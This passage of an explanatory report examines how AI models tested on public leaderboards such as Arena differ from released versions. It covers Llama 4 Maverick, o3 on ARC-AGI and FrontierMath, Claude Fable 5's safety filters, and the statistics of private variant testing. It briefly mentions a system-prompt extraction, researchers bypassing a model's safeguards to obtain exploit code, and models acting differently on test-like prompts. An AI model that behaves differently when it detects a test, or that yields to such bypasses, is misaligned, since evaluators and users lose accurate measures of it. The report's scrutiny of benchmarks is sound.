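# Evaluation-Tuned Model Variants and the Integrity of Public AI Model Comparisons

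## What does a public ranking of AI models compare?

Public rankings of AI models order competing systems by their test results or by users' votes. Customers consult them when choosing a product, and developers quote them at launches. The best known comes from Arena, which ranks models by users' votes between two anonymous answers. Arena opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and later took the name LMArena. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), who audited Arena in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, write that benchmarks also influence research directions and funding decisions.

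The system with a high score in a public ranking is not always the one on sale or available for download, though readers assume it is. A developer can enter a version tuned to please the judges and release a different one, as Meta did with Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, or can test many versions privately and publish only the best result. In this report, the tested model is the exact version and configuration that produced a published score, and the released model is the version and configuration that the public can use or download. Each is made up of parts, any of which can differ between the two.

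### The parts of a deployed model

The core of an AI model is its weights, the billions of numbers that are set during training and used to predict what comes next in a text. A developer first trains the weights on a very large body of text. Further rounds of training, called post-training, teach the model to hold a conversation, follow instructions, refuse certain requests and write in a certain manner. Developers save the weights many times along the way, and each saved copy is called a checkpoint. Singh and colleagues point out that towards the end, developers typically have several candidates that share an origin but differ in post-training, each a little better at something. Versions of a model that differ in training, settings or instructions are called variants.

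Users of an AI service never interact with a model's weights alone. The service's operator puts a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, before the user's message, and it can override the user's request. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) gives an example from Arena's web programming board in *12 posts tagged “lm-arena”*. Willison asked for a page with "No React", a popular programming library, but both competing models used React anyway. The cause was the board's system prompt, which Willison got the models to display with a second request. It described each model as an expert React engineer.

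The operator also sets a reasoning budget, which limits how much reasoning a model can write before it answers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists five levels, from low to max, under a single model name. Tools such as web search give a model abilities that its weights lack. A harness, the program through which a model edits files and runs code, does the same. Safety filters, often separate AI systems, screen requests and can stop the main model from responding.

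The last part is hosting, the machines and software that run the weights. A host may store the weights at lower numerical precision to save memory, which can slightly change the model's answers. For this reason, the text board that Arena (2026) published on 22 November lists Meta's Llama 3.1 405B twice, at rank 252 in a 16-bit format and at rank 255 in an 8-bit format. An endpoint is the network address at which a provider serves a model, with all the settings applied there.

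Users of Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic launched in June 2026, could get replies from two different models. Anthropic also released the underlying model under the name Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Fable 5, the version for everyone else, had filters for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model by training on its answers. When a filter flagged a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, wrote the reply. Anthropic said this affected fewer than 5% of sessions.

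According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, blocked biology requests now go to Claude Opus 5, while blocked requests about offensive hacking still go to Opus 4.8. Anthropic's own apps make this switch by default. Customers who use the API, the interface for other software, get no answer to a blocked request unless they have configured a fallback. A test of virology questions run under the name "Fable 5" would therefore largely measure Opus 5 in the app and record repeated refusals over the API without a fallback.

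### Snapshots and aliases

One name can also refer to different weights at different times. The name may be an alias, which the provider can redirect at any time from one snapshot (a fixed version of a model) to a newer one. OpenAI's *Changelog* lists new snapshots for the alias `chat-latest` on 5 May, 28 May, 24 June and 6 August 2026, and OpenAI replaced the snapshot again on 7 October. A score measured under that name in May therefore describes a model that the name no longer refers to.

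It is hard to tell from a model's name whether it is an alias or a snapshot. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* explains that `claude-sonnet-4-5` is an alias for the most recent dated snapshot of that version, whereas `claude-sonnet-4-6`, in the same format, is itself a snapshot. Arena deals with this problem by adding dates to names. OpenAI updated `gpt-5.2-chat-latest` on 10 February 2026, and Arena added "gpt-5.2-chat-latest-20260210" to its text board eleven days later, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. Names on the leaderboard can also be reassigned. In March 2026, Arena gave an older version of the image generator grok-imagine-image a dated name and used the plain name for the newest version.

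Even a true snapshot keeps only part of the system constant. Anthropic promises not to change the weights behind each model ID, but reserves the right to change the request router, the safety filters and the sampling logic, which picks each next word from the model's probabilities. It says that these updates occasionally produce minor differences in behaviour. "Minor" is probably fair for most uses, but it is too mild for biology questions on the Fable models, where a filter update like that of 6 August 2026 can determine whether the named model answers at all.

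### Three kinds of public comparison

Developers publish their own benchmark tables, usually on launch day. They choose the tests, the rival models and the settings, and they can use configurations that nobody else has. Anthropic published a joint table for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, reasoning that the two perform alike when the filters aren't triggered. For its hacking tests of Fable 5, it used a mode that blocks flagged requests instead of passing them to Opus 4.8. This is a sensible way to measure a filter, but it differs from the app's default.

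Independent evaluators run the same tests on models from many developers, usually through endpoints that any customer can buy access to. This makes the tested model less likely to differ from the released one, at least on the day of the test. One such company, Artificial Analysis, combines ten evaluations into an index and includes the configuration in the model's name. cedanl's *Live Data Story* reproduces its label "Claude Fable 5 (Adaptive Reasoning, Max Effort, Opus 4.8 Fallback)". The label is clumsy, but it gives the reasoning mode, effort level and fallback model, which "Claude Fable 5" alone would not.

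Arena judges answers by voter preference rather than against an answer key, and voters may prefer an answer for its accuracy, tone or appearance. Epoch AI's *Text Arena (Coding)* page defines the skills needed to do well on the web-programming leaderboard as those needed to make an application both appealing and functional.

### One Arena battle, from prompt to vote

When a user types a prompt, Arena draws two models, sends them the prompt and shows their answers side by side without the models' names. The user can ask the same pair follow-up questions, then votes for the better of the two or declares a tie. Arena then reveals the names and, according to its *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode*, sends the next prompt to a newly drawn pair. *Chatbot Arena* (2024), the platform's founding paper, presents this design as a way to collect fresh prompts that resemble real use. Votes do not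 count towards the ranking if users already know the names when they cast them.

Since May 2026, Arena has also converted a tenth of ordinary one-model chats into battles and counted the votes. Arena found that these votes favored the answer on the left and models from the same company as the one that had been answering before. It now estimates both biases and removes them from the scores.

Some of the models that Arena compares have not been released. Arena's *FAQ* explains that these pre-release models appear in battles under code names, and that a provider may test several variants before choosing one to launch. Arena reports the scores from this private testing only to the developer, and publishes a score only for a model that is later released to the public.

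### From votes to a score

By 22 November 2026 Arena's text board rested on 9,241,799 votes over 427 entries. To turn votes into a ranking, Arena uses the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives every contestant a single number for strength, here the Arena score, and assumes that the chance of a win depends only on the difference between two scores:

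P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400))

Suppose A leads B by 50 points. The exponent is −50/400, or −0.125, and 10 to that power is about 0.75. A's probability of winning is then 1/1.75, or about 57%, which is roughly four wins for every three losses. On the November board, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had 1,527 points and GLM-5.3-Flash, a much cheaper model, had 1,476. The formula predicts that voters would prefer the cheaper model in about 43 of 100 decided battles.

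Gaps near the top are smaller still. First place led fifteenth by only 34 points, which corresponds to a 55% win rate. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked tenth at its high reasoning setting, with 1,501 points, and fourteenth in the entry without that label, with 1,494. That seven-point gap corresponds to a difference of about one vote in a hundred.

A computer fits the scores to all the votes at once. For each battle, a trial set of scores implies a probability for the answer that won, and the penalty is the negative logarithm of that probability, so a confident wrong prediction gets a large penalty. The computer adjusts the scores until the total penalty is as small as possible. A win over a strong opponent raises a score more than a win over a weak one, a difference that a simple average of win rates would miss. Arena's *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* explains how further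 terms can be added to the same equation, which is how its corrections for answer position and writing style work.

Singh and colleagues set out conditions that must hold for the scores to mean what they seem to mean. These include transitive strength, so that if A beats B and B beats C, A should also beat C. The comparisons must also form a connected network. If two groups of models never met, even through a chain of common opponents, one could add 100 points to every model in one group and the scores would fit the votes equally well. Removing models from battles weakens these connections, and Singh and colleagues found that Arena had almost stopped showing 205 of 243 public models without announcing it.

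The remaining condition is unbiased sampling, meaning that the battles behind a score fairly represent the model's performance. Michigan Engineering's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025) reports a comparison of ranking systems in which Bradley–Terry was accurate only when each model had an equal number of comparisons. Arena's comparison counts were far from equal in early 2025. Singh and colleagues found models from Google and OpenAI in up to 34% of a day's battles, while the peak for the small developer Reka was 3.3%. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* responds that Arena reweights the votes when it fits the scores, so sampling rates cannot bias them. Reweighting can correct for how often the platform draws a model, but not for a developer's choice of which result to publish.

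Rankings have two further limits, even when everyone competes fairly. First, scores are noisy. Singh and colleagues entered one checkpoint twice under separate names, and the copies scored 1,069 and 1,052. Second, scores depend on what voters ask. When Arena (2026) counts only prompts about software, Claude Opus 4.7 at its high setting rises from tenth place to fifth, and Claude Fable 5.2, eighth overall, drops out of the top fifteen.

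### When the tested model is not the released model

In the formula, A is a label, and votes go to whatever system answers under it. The statistics can't show whether customers will get the same system. Singh and colleagues found in 2025 that Arena did not guarantee that the version on its leaderboard matched the one in the public API. The two versions can fail to match in five ways.

- The developer tunes a variant for the test and releases another.
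- The developer tests several variants and publishes the highest score. Since every score contains some luck, the highest of several tends to be too high, even if the winning variant is the one that goes on sale.
- The settings differ. OpenAI made medium the default reasoning effort for GPT-5.5, while the version that Arena added to its text board on 27 April 2026 ran at high. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, the rules of that same month, also let a provider choose the system prompt for a public model under test.
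- The provider changes the model or its filters after the test. Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 after its launch and later redeployed it; in July 2026 Arena recalculated the model's scores on four boards from votes cast since 1 July.
- Another host serves the model. Arena lists copies of the image generator Seedream 4 that ran on the hosting company fal.ai separately from the one on its maker's own endpoint, because of differences in hosting.

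In all these cases, the same test could give a different result if it were run again on the model the public gets. Two better-known problems with AI benchmarks lack this feature. The first is contamination, in which test questions leak into the training data and a model scores well because it has seen the answers. The tested model can have the same weights, settings and host as the released one, so repeating the test would give the same inflated score. Arena's fresh prompts protect it from verbatim leaks, but less well from training on similar prompts. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's fine-tuning mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed test drawn from Arena prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%.

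The other problem arises when a model behaves differently on prompts that look like a test. Here too, the public may receive the same weights the evaluator tested, and repeating the test would give the same result because the repeated prompts would also look like a test. Proving that the tested and released models are identical would not reveal either problem.

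## In which documented cases did the tested model differ from the released one?

### Llama 4 Maverick

In the first week of April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick, two models whose weights anyone could download. Willison reproduces the announcement by Ahmad Al-Dahle, then Meta's head of generative AI. Al-Dahle wrote that Maverick beat OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash on a broad range of benchmarks, and he cited "an experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417" on Arena, whose scores use the 400-point scale of Elo chess ratings. The experimental version ranked second on the leaderboard.

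Read strictly, the sentence disclosed that the score belonged to an experimental chat version rather than the model available for download. But the disclosure came in the middle of a list of Maverick's merits, and Al-Dahle didn't explain how the two versions differed. Readers noticed the mismatch almost immediately, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*.

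Arena responded on 8 April in a statement quoted by Willison (2025). It publicly released more than 2,000 battle results and promised to update its policies and rank the version on Hugging Face, the site where developers post downloadable weights. The leaderboard entry was named Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental, and Arena wrote that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference".

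Arena's charge was narrower than cheating. It said Meta's interpretation of the policy "did not match what we expect from model providers", which more or less concedes that the policy left room for interpretation. The entry's name on Arena's own leaderboard also included the word "Experimental".

The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* suggests that Meta may have tuned the experimental version to give detailed, well-structured replies with clear formatting. The leaderboard offers some support for this, since Maverick dropped from second place to fifth under style control, which estimates a model's strength with length and formatting held equal. Presentation therefore accounts for part of Maverick's standing, but not all of it, because the model still ranked fifth.

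Arena then ranked the downloadable version, Llama-4-Maverick-17B-128E-Instruct. Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* reports that it placed below GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, most of which had been out for some time. The often repeated figure of 32nd place comes from a user's post on X of 11 April 2025, which is weaker evidence than a saved copy of the leaderboard.

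A fall of thirty places may also be less serious than it sounds, because ranks ignore the size of the gaps between models, which are often small. The released Maverick was not a poor model for its time. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* ranks it 15th of the 101 models tracked at its release, on an index of general capability. The two rankings come from different lists and can't be compared directly, but they suggest that Meta had a model worth releasing.

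In The Verge Today's *Meta llama 4 maverick benchmarks gaming*, Meta spokesperson Ashley Gabriel called the company's Arena entry a chat-optimized version that "also performs well" there. Gabriel said that "we experiment with all types of custom variants" and that Meta had now released its open version.

This defence has some merit, because anyone who downloads Maverick can tune it further for chat, and the experimental version gave an idea of what such tuning might achieve with voters. Still, a score for tuned weights is of limited use to a customer who receives the untuned ones. Gabriel's "also" makes the high score sound like a by-product of ordinary experimenting, whereas Arena said the model was customized for human preference. Arena's description fits better with Singh and colleagues' finding later that month that Meta had tested 27 private variants on Arena before releasing Llama 4.

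### What people at Meta said later

Meta was also accused at the time of manipulating Llama 4's benchmark results more generally, which a Meta executive denied, according to Neowin's *Llama 4 maverick*. Particle.news' *Yann LeCun Says Meta "Fudged" Llama 4 Benchmarks* reports that when outsiders failed to reproduce Meta's published results, Al-Dahle attributed the gaps to differences between cloud services. Hosting can change a model's answers, so this could explain the gaps, but it doesn't explain the Arena result, for which Meta acknowledged that the tested and released versions were different.

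In January 2026, Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, who was leaving to found a company, supported the accusation in an interview with the *Financial Times*. Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'* quotes his admission that the "results were fudged a little bit". LeCun said the team had "used different models for different benchmarks" to improve the results.

LeCun held one of the most senior research posts at Meta and spoke on the record, but he was also on bad terms with the company's new leadership. *Ex-Meta AI Chief Slams New Boss as 'Young' and 'Inexperienced'* (Small, 2026) reports that he used both adjectives for his manager, Alexandr Wang, in the same interview. His remark about different models is also ambiguous. It may mean only that Meta used experimental Maverick on Arena and ordinary Maverick elsewhere, which the public record already establishes. It may also mean that Meta chose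 a suitable variant for each of several benchmarks. That wider claim remains an allegation, and the quoted remarks name neither the benchmarks nor the variants.

LeCun also said that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, was "really upset and basically lost confidence in everyone who was involved". According to LeCun, Zuckerberg then sidelined the whole generative AI organization and set up a new laboratory, Meta Superintelligence Labs, under Wang. A disappointing model alone would have been reason enough to reorganize, so it is hard to tell how much of this the benchmark affair caused.

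### OpenAI's o3 on ARC-AGI

OpenAI confirmed that the o3 model ARC Prize tested differed from the released one, and ARC Prize published a list of the differences. ARC Prize is a nonprofit that runs ARC-AGI, a benchmark of abstract reasoning puzzles. In December 2024, OpenAI invited it to join a series of launch announcements. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reports that "OpenAI's new o3 system" scored 75.7% on a partly private set of puzzles within the public leaderboard's $10,000 compute limit. A configuration that used 172 times as much computation to answer scored 87.5%.

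OpenAI released o3 on 16 April 2025 and confirmed that it was not the model ARC Prize had tested in December 2024, which ARC Prize now calls "o3-preview". Six days later, ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) gave the released model's scores on the same benchmark.

| Version | Compute setting | Score on ARC-AGI-1 |
|---|---|---|
| o3-preview, December 2024 | Low | 75.7% |
| o3-preview, December 2024 | High (172 times low) | 87.5% |
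| Released o3, April 2025 | Low | 41% |
| Released o3, April 2025 | Medium | 53%, with 7 of 100 tasks unanswered |
| Released o3, April 2025 | High | No valid score |

The compute settings for the o3 preview and the released o3 are not on the same scale. "Low" for the preview was a compute budget for ARC Prize's test, while "low" for the released model is an option customers can select. OpenAI indicated that the released o3 does not offer as much compute as the preview had. Comparing the two "low" rows would therefore overstate the effect of changing the model.

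The most useful comparison is between the preview's low setting and the released model's medium setting, where the preview scored nearly 23 points higher. Some of the gap comes from how ARC Prize scored missing answers. The released model failed to return an answer on seven tasks, which were all marked wrong. If it had solved all seven, it would have scored 60%, still almost 16 points below the preview.

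The results at the high setting can't show whether the released model differed from the tested one. The released model answered only 37 of 100 tasks and got 82% of those right, so its score on the full set could be anywhere from about 30% to 93%. ARC Prize also noticed that the tasks it finished first were the easier ones. ARC Prize left these runs off its leaderboard and warned against treating them as results.

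ARC Prize lists several differences between the preview and the released o3 besides compute. The released o3 is a different model that accepts images as well as text and is further tuned for chat and products. OpenAI said that it had included 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset in the preview's training data but had not trained the released model directly on ARC-AGI. ARC Prize had already disclosed in December that the preview was trained on the benchmark's public training set, which contains puzzles of the same kind as those in the test.

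Raising the compute setting from low to high added about 12 points to the preview's score, and raising it from low to medium added 12 to the released model's. The weights presumably stayed the same in both cases, so settings alone can move the score by that much. The remaining gap of 16 to 23 points is larger than either increase, which suggests that the change of model or training data also mattered. Without compute figures in common units for both versions, outsiders can't tell how much of the gap comes from each cause.

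### The same model on FrontierMath

OpenAI's December announcement also included a score on FrontierMath, a mostly private set of mathematics problems that typically take a specialist several hours each. OpenAI said that o3 had solved more than 25% of them, while most rival models solved around 2%, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3*. On 18 April 2025, two days after the release, Epoch AI, which created and runs the benchmark, published its own result of about 10% for the released o3.

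This case looks similar to the ARC-AGI one, but there is much less evidence that the released model was weaker. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower* points out that OpenAI's December results also included a lower-bound score, which matched Epoch AI's figure. OpenAI had publicized the higher number. Readers of the original chart could have predicted a score close to 10%.

Epoch AI gave three possible reasons for the difference, none of which requires different weights. OpenAI may have used a more powerful scaffold (also called a harness), allowed more compute, or tested on different problems. Epoch AI used a February 2025 set of 290 problems, while OpenAI may have used a November 2024 set of 180.

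The effect of the last of these, the change of problems, can be checked roughly. A score of 25% on 180 problems is 45 correct answers. Suppose the larger set contained all of the earlier problems. Even if the model failed all 110 new ones, it would have scored 45 out of 290, or 15.5%, which is still above 10%. The calculation doesn't hold if the two sets overlapped less. Differences in compute, scaffold and model could explain the rest of the drop, in unknown proportions.

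Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* states that OpenAI commissioned 300 of the benchmark's questions, owns them, and has access to the problems and solutions except for a holdout set of 50. Access alone does not show that OpenAI trained on the questions.

A new test today would not resolve the dispute either. On 12 June 2026, Epoch AI released a major update that addressed errors in 42% of the problems, so a score on the corrected set would measure something different from the 25% and 10% scores.

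### Claude Fable 5 before and after July 2026

Claude Fable 5 is the only one of these cases in which the served system changed on a known date and was independently tested before and after the change. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the order of events. Anthropic launched the model on 9 June. Amazon researchers then bypassed its safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, produce code that showed how to exploit them. On 12 June the US government responded with export controls that barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off every user.

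The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned the next day. Bove (2026) called this "a fragile truce" in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

The system returned with a new safety filter, and Anthropic announced no change to the weights. Anthropic had trained the filter to catch the technique in the Amazon report, which it blocked in over 99% of cases. Claude Opus 4.8 would still answer the blocked requests. Anthropic warned that the new filter would also flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

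Mercor, the company behind the APEX benchmarks, had tested the June version and repeated its tests after the relaunch. According to Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed*, the score on APEX-SWE, a software engineering test, fell by roughly 10 points to 54.8%. Almost all of the loss came from the half of the test in which the model diagnoses faults from the kind of data that running software produces. The score on that half fell from 69.7% to 50.3%, while the score on the other half, which covers integration work, fell by two points. On APEX-Agents, a test of professional services tasks, the score barely changed, from 43.6% to 43.3%.

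Mercor attributes the drop to the filter. This is an inference, because Mercor did not report how many tasks went to Opus 4.8, but it is a strong one, because the drop occurred almost entirely in debugging, where Anthropic had predicted false alarms. If Mercor is right, customers with debugging work got a noticeably weaker product in July under the same name and, as far as anyone has shown, with the same weights.

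Arena's scores for Fable 5 also came from both periods. The model entered five boards on 10 June, one day after launch. Doroshenko (2026), in *AI Benchmark Digest*, recorded its score on the Code board as 1,665 points, 98 ahead of Claude Opus 4.7, equivalent to winning about 64% of decided battles between the two. Arena added the model to its Search board on 15 June, when it was no longer available to anyone. On 1 July, Arena (2026) announced that Fable 5 was back and open to votes. On 12 July, Arena recalculated the scores on the Code, Vision, Document and Search boards, using only votes cast on or after 1 July.

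The changelog gives no reason. The most likely reason is that the system had changed on exactly that date, so pooling the votes would have produced a score for a mixture of two systems. This doesn't fully explain the changelog entry, which leaves out the Text board, although the new filter applied there too, and includes boards for images and documents, where debugging requests are presumably less common.

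The early votes may also have been too few or unrepresentative. Arena has rescored a model for a similar reason before. In May 2026, it updated the score of the image generator gpt-image-2 to reflect the platform's "full user base" and did not mention any change to the model.

Even in June, the name "Fable 5" covered more than one system. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, describes how independent testers coped when the filters blocked their questions. Vals AI, which tests models on economically useful tasks, published two sets of scores. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 93.2% and ranked second when Opus 4.8 answered the blocked questions, but scored 55.6% and ranked 94th when each refusal counted as a failure. On Vals AI's overall index, counting refusals as failures lowered the score only from 75.1% to 74.9%.

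Artificial Analysis counted the replacement answers, which covered roughly 8% of the tasks in its index, and published a blended score. Testers who wanted to separate the two models had to check the logs of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, because it recorded each switch there instead of in the answer. ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests because Anthropic required users to let it keep prompts and outputs for 30 days, and ARC Prize did not want to expose its private questions.

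These scoring rules are all valid. The blended score suits customers who have set up the fallback, and the score that counts refusals suits those who haven't. Neither score isolates the underlying model's ability.

### Hosts and labels in Arena's changelog

Arena's changelog also records cases that attracted far less attention, several of them involving image generators on rented infrastructure. Arena added ByteDance's Seedream 4 on 12 September 2025 and a high-resolution version four days later. On 25 September it added Seedream-4-2k, which ran on ByteDance's official endpoint, alongside two entries for copies on fal.ai. Arena did not specify the hosting differences that led it to list them separately. The entries' names suggest that resolution may have varied along with the host, in which case a gap between their scores would be weak evidence of an effect from hosting alone.

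The image generator Cosmos3-Super-Text2Image joined Arena's leaderboard on 5 June 2026 in an ordinary and an "Agentic" version. For the first two months, the published scores described copies hosted on fal.ai, which Arena didn't mention in its original announcement. On 4 August, Arena announced that both scores now reflected the models' "native endpoints instead of fal.ai", but it gave neither the size of the change nor the reason for it. The switch doesn't show that fal.ai served a faulty copy, but it does show that Arena thought the maker's own endpoint was a better basis for a score.

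Arena treated the host as part of the model's identity for Seedream 4, but it has not always treated a second endpoint as a second model. In October 2025 it began removing battles in which a model had faced itself, which had happened on the rare occasions when Arena briefly served one model from two endpoints at once. Both decisions are defensible, but a reader can't tell from the model name alone which convention applies.

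Other corrections changed only the name. Arena listed xAI's grok-4-fast from 19 September 2025. On 5 December, a day after adding a separate reasoning version, it renamed the first entry grok-4-fast-chat "to better reflect the specific model variant". In the eleven weeks before the change, someone who used the model with reasoning turned on could easily have assumed the score applied to that version. Similarly, Arena added trinity-large in February 2026 and renamed it trinity-large-preview in April.

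Amazon's entries come closest in form to the Maverick case. Between October 2025 and March 2026, Arena added five versions of a model called amazon-nova-experimental-chat to its text board, each with a date in its name. As with Meta's entry, the word "experimental" indicates that the model may not be a product, and the changelog doesn't connect any of the five to a released model. Maverick became a scandal because Meta used the experimental version's score to advertise the downloadable model, and the changelog contains no sign that Amazon did the same.

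### The cases side by side

The last column separates what the evidence establishes from what people have alleged or inferred.

| Case | What differed | What the developer or Arena disclosed | Who found it | Size of the gap | What followed | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick on Arena, 2025 | A chat-tuned variant held the score; Meta released other weights | The words "experimental chat version" | Readers, within days | 2nd place against a reported 32nd | Arena published battles, ranked the download and updated its policies | Mismatch established; exact lower rank rests on a user's post |
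| Llama 4 on other benchmarks, 2025 | Possibly a different variant for each test | A Meta executive denied manipulation | LeCun, in January 2026 | Unknown | By LeCun's account, Zuckerberg lost confidence in the team | Alleged |
| o3 on ARC-AGI-1, 2024–25 | Model, training data and compute | OpenAI confirmed the difference at release | OpenAI and ARC Prize | 75.7% (preview, low) against 53% (released, medium) | ARC Prize corrected its December post and tested the released model | Mismatch established; share of each cause unknown |
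| o3 on FrontierMath, 2024–25 | Model; possibly compute, scaffold and problem set | A lower-bound score beside the headline figure | Epoch AI | Over 25% against about 10% | Epoch AI published its result with possible explanations | Scores established; effect of the model change unproven |
| Claude Fable 5, June–July 2026 | Safety filter; no announced change to the weights | Anthropic announced the filter and its false alarms | Anthropic; Mercor measured the effect | About 10 points on APEX-SWE, almost none on APEX-Agents | Arena recalculated four boards from votes since 1 July | Filter change established; Arena's reason inferred |
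| Seedream 4 on Arena, 2025 | Host, possibly resolution | Arena named the host in the entries | Arena | Not stated | Separate entries for each host | Established, cause unspecified |
| Cosmos3 on Arena, 2026 | Host | Arena named the first host only when it replaced the scores | Arena | Not stated | Scores from the native endpoints replaced the old ones | Change of host established; effect on quality unknown |

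## How far can testing many private variants raise a score?

The experimental Maverick was one of many unreleased models on Arena that spring. Singh and colleagues found 27 private variants from Meta, ten from Google and seven from Amazon that were on the main board between January and March 2025. Meta had another 16 on the vision board, where users ask about images. A developer who sees its variants' scores before deciding which to publish will tend to pick one that was both good and lucky. Much of the dispute over *The Leaderboard Illusion* was about how many points this selection adds, with figures ranging from 11 to more than 100.

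### How Singh and colleagues found the variants

The audit covered about 2 million battles and 243 public models from 42 providers. Arena's published battle records don't show private testing, because Arena appears to remove the private battles before releasing them. Singh and colleagues therefore wrote a script that ran about 150 battles a day on the site, 5,864 in all. In most battles, it asked the two anonymous models who they were. Arena discards votes in conversations where a model reveals its identity, so the script was unlikely to distort the ranking. As a further precaution, the script then asked a trivial question, such as the capital of England, and voted for a tie.

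A variant code-named kronus answered 73 times that it was Llama, trained by Meta. The evidence is thinner for seven of Meta's 27 variants, unicorn-engine-1 to unicorn-engine-7, which each identified themselves four times or fewer, and two only once. Models can also be wrong about who made them. Singh and colleagues recognized from the names of several variants that called themselves ChatGPT that they were experimental systems run by Arena. Another 14 variants remained unidentified.

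The script probably missed some variants too. It found six from Cohere, whereas Arena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* gives a total of nine since January 2025, though that covers a slightly longer period.

Eight of the paper's thirteen authors worked at Cohere or its research arm, and Cohere's models compete on Arena. The paper discloses this and also discloses that Cohere's four variants on the main board were part of the study. It explains that the study grew out of Cohere's complaint that Arena was showing its Aya Expanse model too rarely. Cohere's interest is a reason to read the paper's language about "preferred providers" with some care, but less of a reason to doubt the counts, since the paper lists every code name with sample answers and invites corrections.

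The two sides disagree less about favouritism than they seem to. Singh and colleagues call the testing of many variants an unstated policy that benefited a few companies, and they found no academic lab using it. Arena replies that its policy on unreleased models has been public since 1 March 2024, and that any provider may submit as many variants as capacity allows. But Arena also promised that a future policy would "explicitly state" that providers may test multiple variants, so the old one presumably did not. A small lab could easily have read the old policy without realizing that it was allowed to enter ten variants.

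### The best of N

Arena first responded to the paper by citing its rule that it publishes scores only for released models. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, found this response disappointing. A developer can still look at the scores of all its variants, release the one with the highest score and leave the other scores unpublished.

The gain from doing this follows from a short calculation. Suppose that a developer tests N variants whose true Arena scores scatter around an average μ with a standard deviation of τ points. (The standard deviation is the usual measure of spread. About two thirds of the variants will lie within τ points of the average.) Arena can only estimate a true score from a limited number of votes, which adds a random error with a standard deviation of σ points. For each variant:

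observed score = μ + true difference + luck

The true difference and the luck are independent, so their variances add up, and the observed scores have a standard deviation of √(τ² + σ²). If both follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, the highest observed score will on average exceed μ by

lead = e_N × √(τ² + σ²)

Here e_N is the average value of the largest of N draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It is 0.56 for two draws, 1.54 for ten and 2.00 for 27.

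True differences between the variants account for a share τ²/(τ² + σ²) of the variance in observed scores. The same share of the winner's expected lead is real, and the rest is luck. If the variants are identical, τ is zero and the whole lead is luck. If they differ, the real share approaches one as Arena collects more votes and σ shrinks.

With 27 variants, τ = 15 and σ = 10, the combined spread is √(225 + 100), or about 18 points, and the expected lead is about 36. About 25 of those points (225/325, or 69%) are real, and the other 11 are luck. The table gives the result for other numbers of variants with the same τ and σ.

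| Variants tested | Expected lead of the winner | Real part | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 7 | 3 |
| 5 | 21 | 15 | 6 |
| 10 | 28 | 19 | 9 |
| 27 | 36 | 25 | 11 |
| 100 | 45 | 31 | 14 |

The first few variants bring most of the gain. Testing 100 variants instead of 27 adds only nine points, so the exact count matters little. If the seven unicorn engines turned out not to be Meta's, the lead in this example would fall from 36 points to 34.

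The values of τ and σ matter much more. A σ of 10 is realistic for a variant with about 1,200 votes, but the τ of 15 is a guess. Singh and colleagues had no access to the scores of the private variants they found, so the calculation shows how much 27 tests could raise a score, but not how much Meta actually gained.

### What fresh votes remove

The 11 points of luck come from the votes used to select the winner. Luck in later votes is as likely to lower the winner's score as to raise it, so a score computed from new votes alone would on average be 25 points above μ instead of 36. If Arena pools the old and new votes, the effect of the luck shrinks gradually. Half of it is gone when the winner has twice as many votes as it had at selection, and nine tenths when it has ten times as many.

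Hays, Li and colleagues (2026) likewise conclude in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* that developers can't benefit from lucky results in private testing as long as the platform leaves the private votes out of the public score.

By its own account, Arena in early 2025 announced a privately tested model once the model had gathered 2,000 votes "since the beginning of testing". The first published score could therefore rest entirely on the votes that the developer had used to pick the winner. If a developer tested 27 identical variants with 2,000 votes each, chance alone would raise the winner's score by about 16 points.

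In its reply, Arena promised that if a developer tested more than ten variants in parallel, it would mark such scores as provisional until another 2,000 votes came in. By then, pooling the old and new votes would have cut the 16 points of luck to eight. A developer who tested exactly ten identical variants would avoid the label and still gain about 12 points from luck at launch.

The 25 real points remain however many votes come in, because they reflect Arena voters' actual preference for this variant over the other variants. The developer may have found a better model, or only the one whose tone and length best suit those voters. The formula can't distinguish these cases, because τ measures only differences in voters' preferences.

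New votes are also evidence only about the variant that receives them. Another 10,000 votes for the experimental Maverick would have made its score very precise, but nobody could download that variant.

### Eleven points or a hundred

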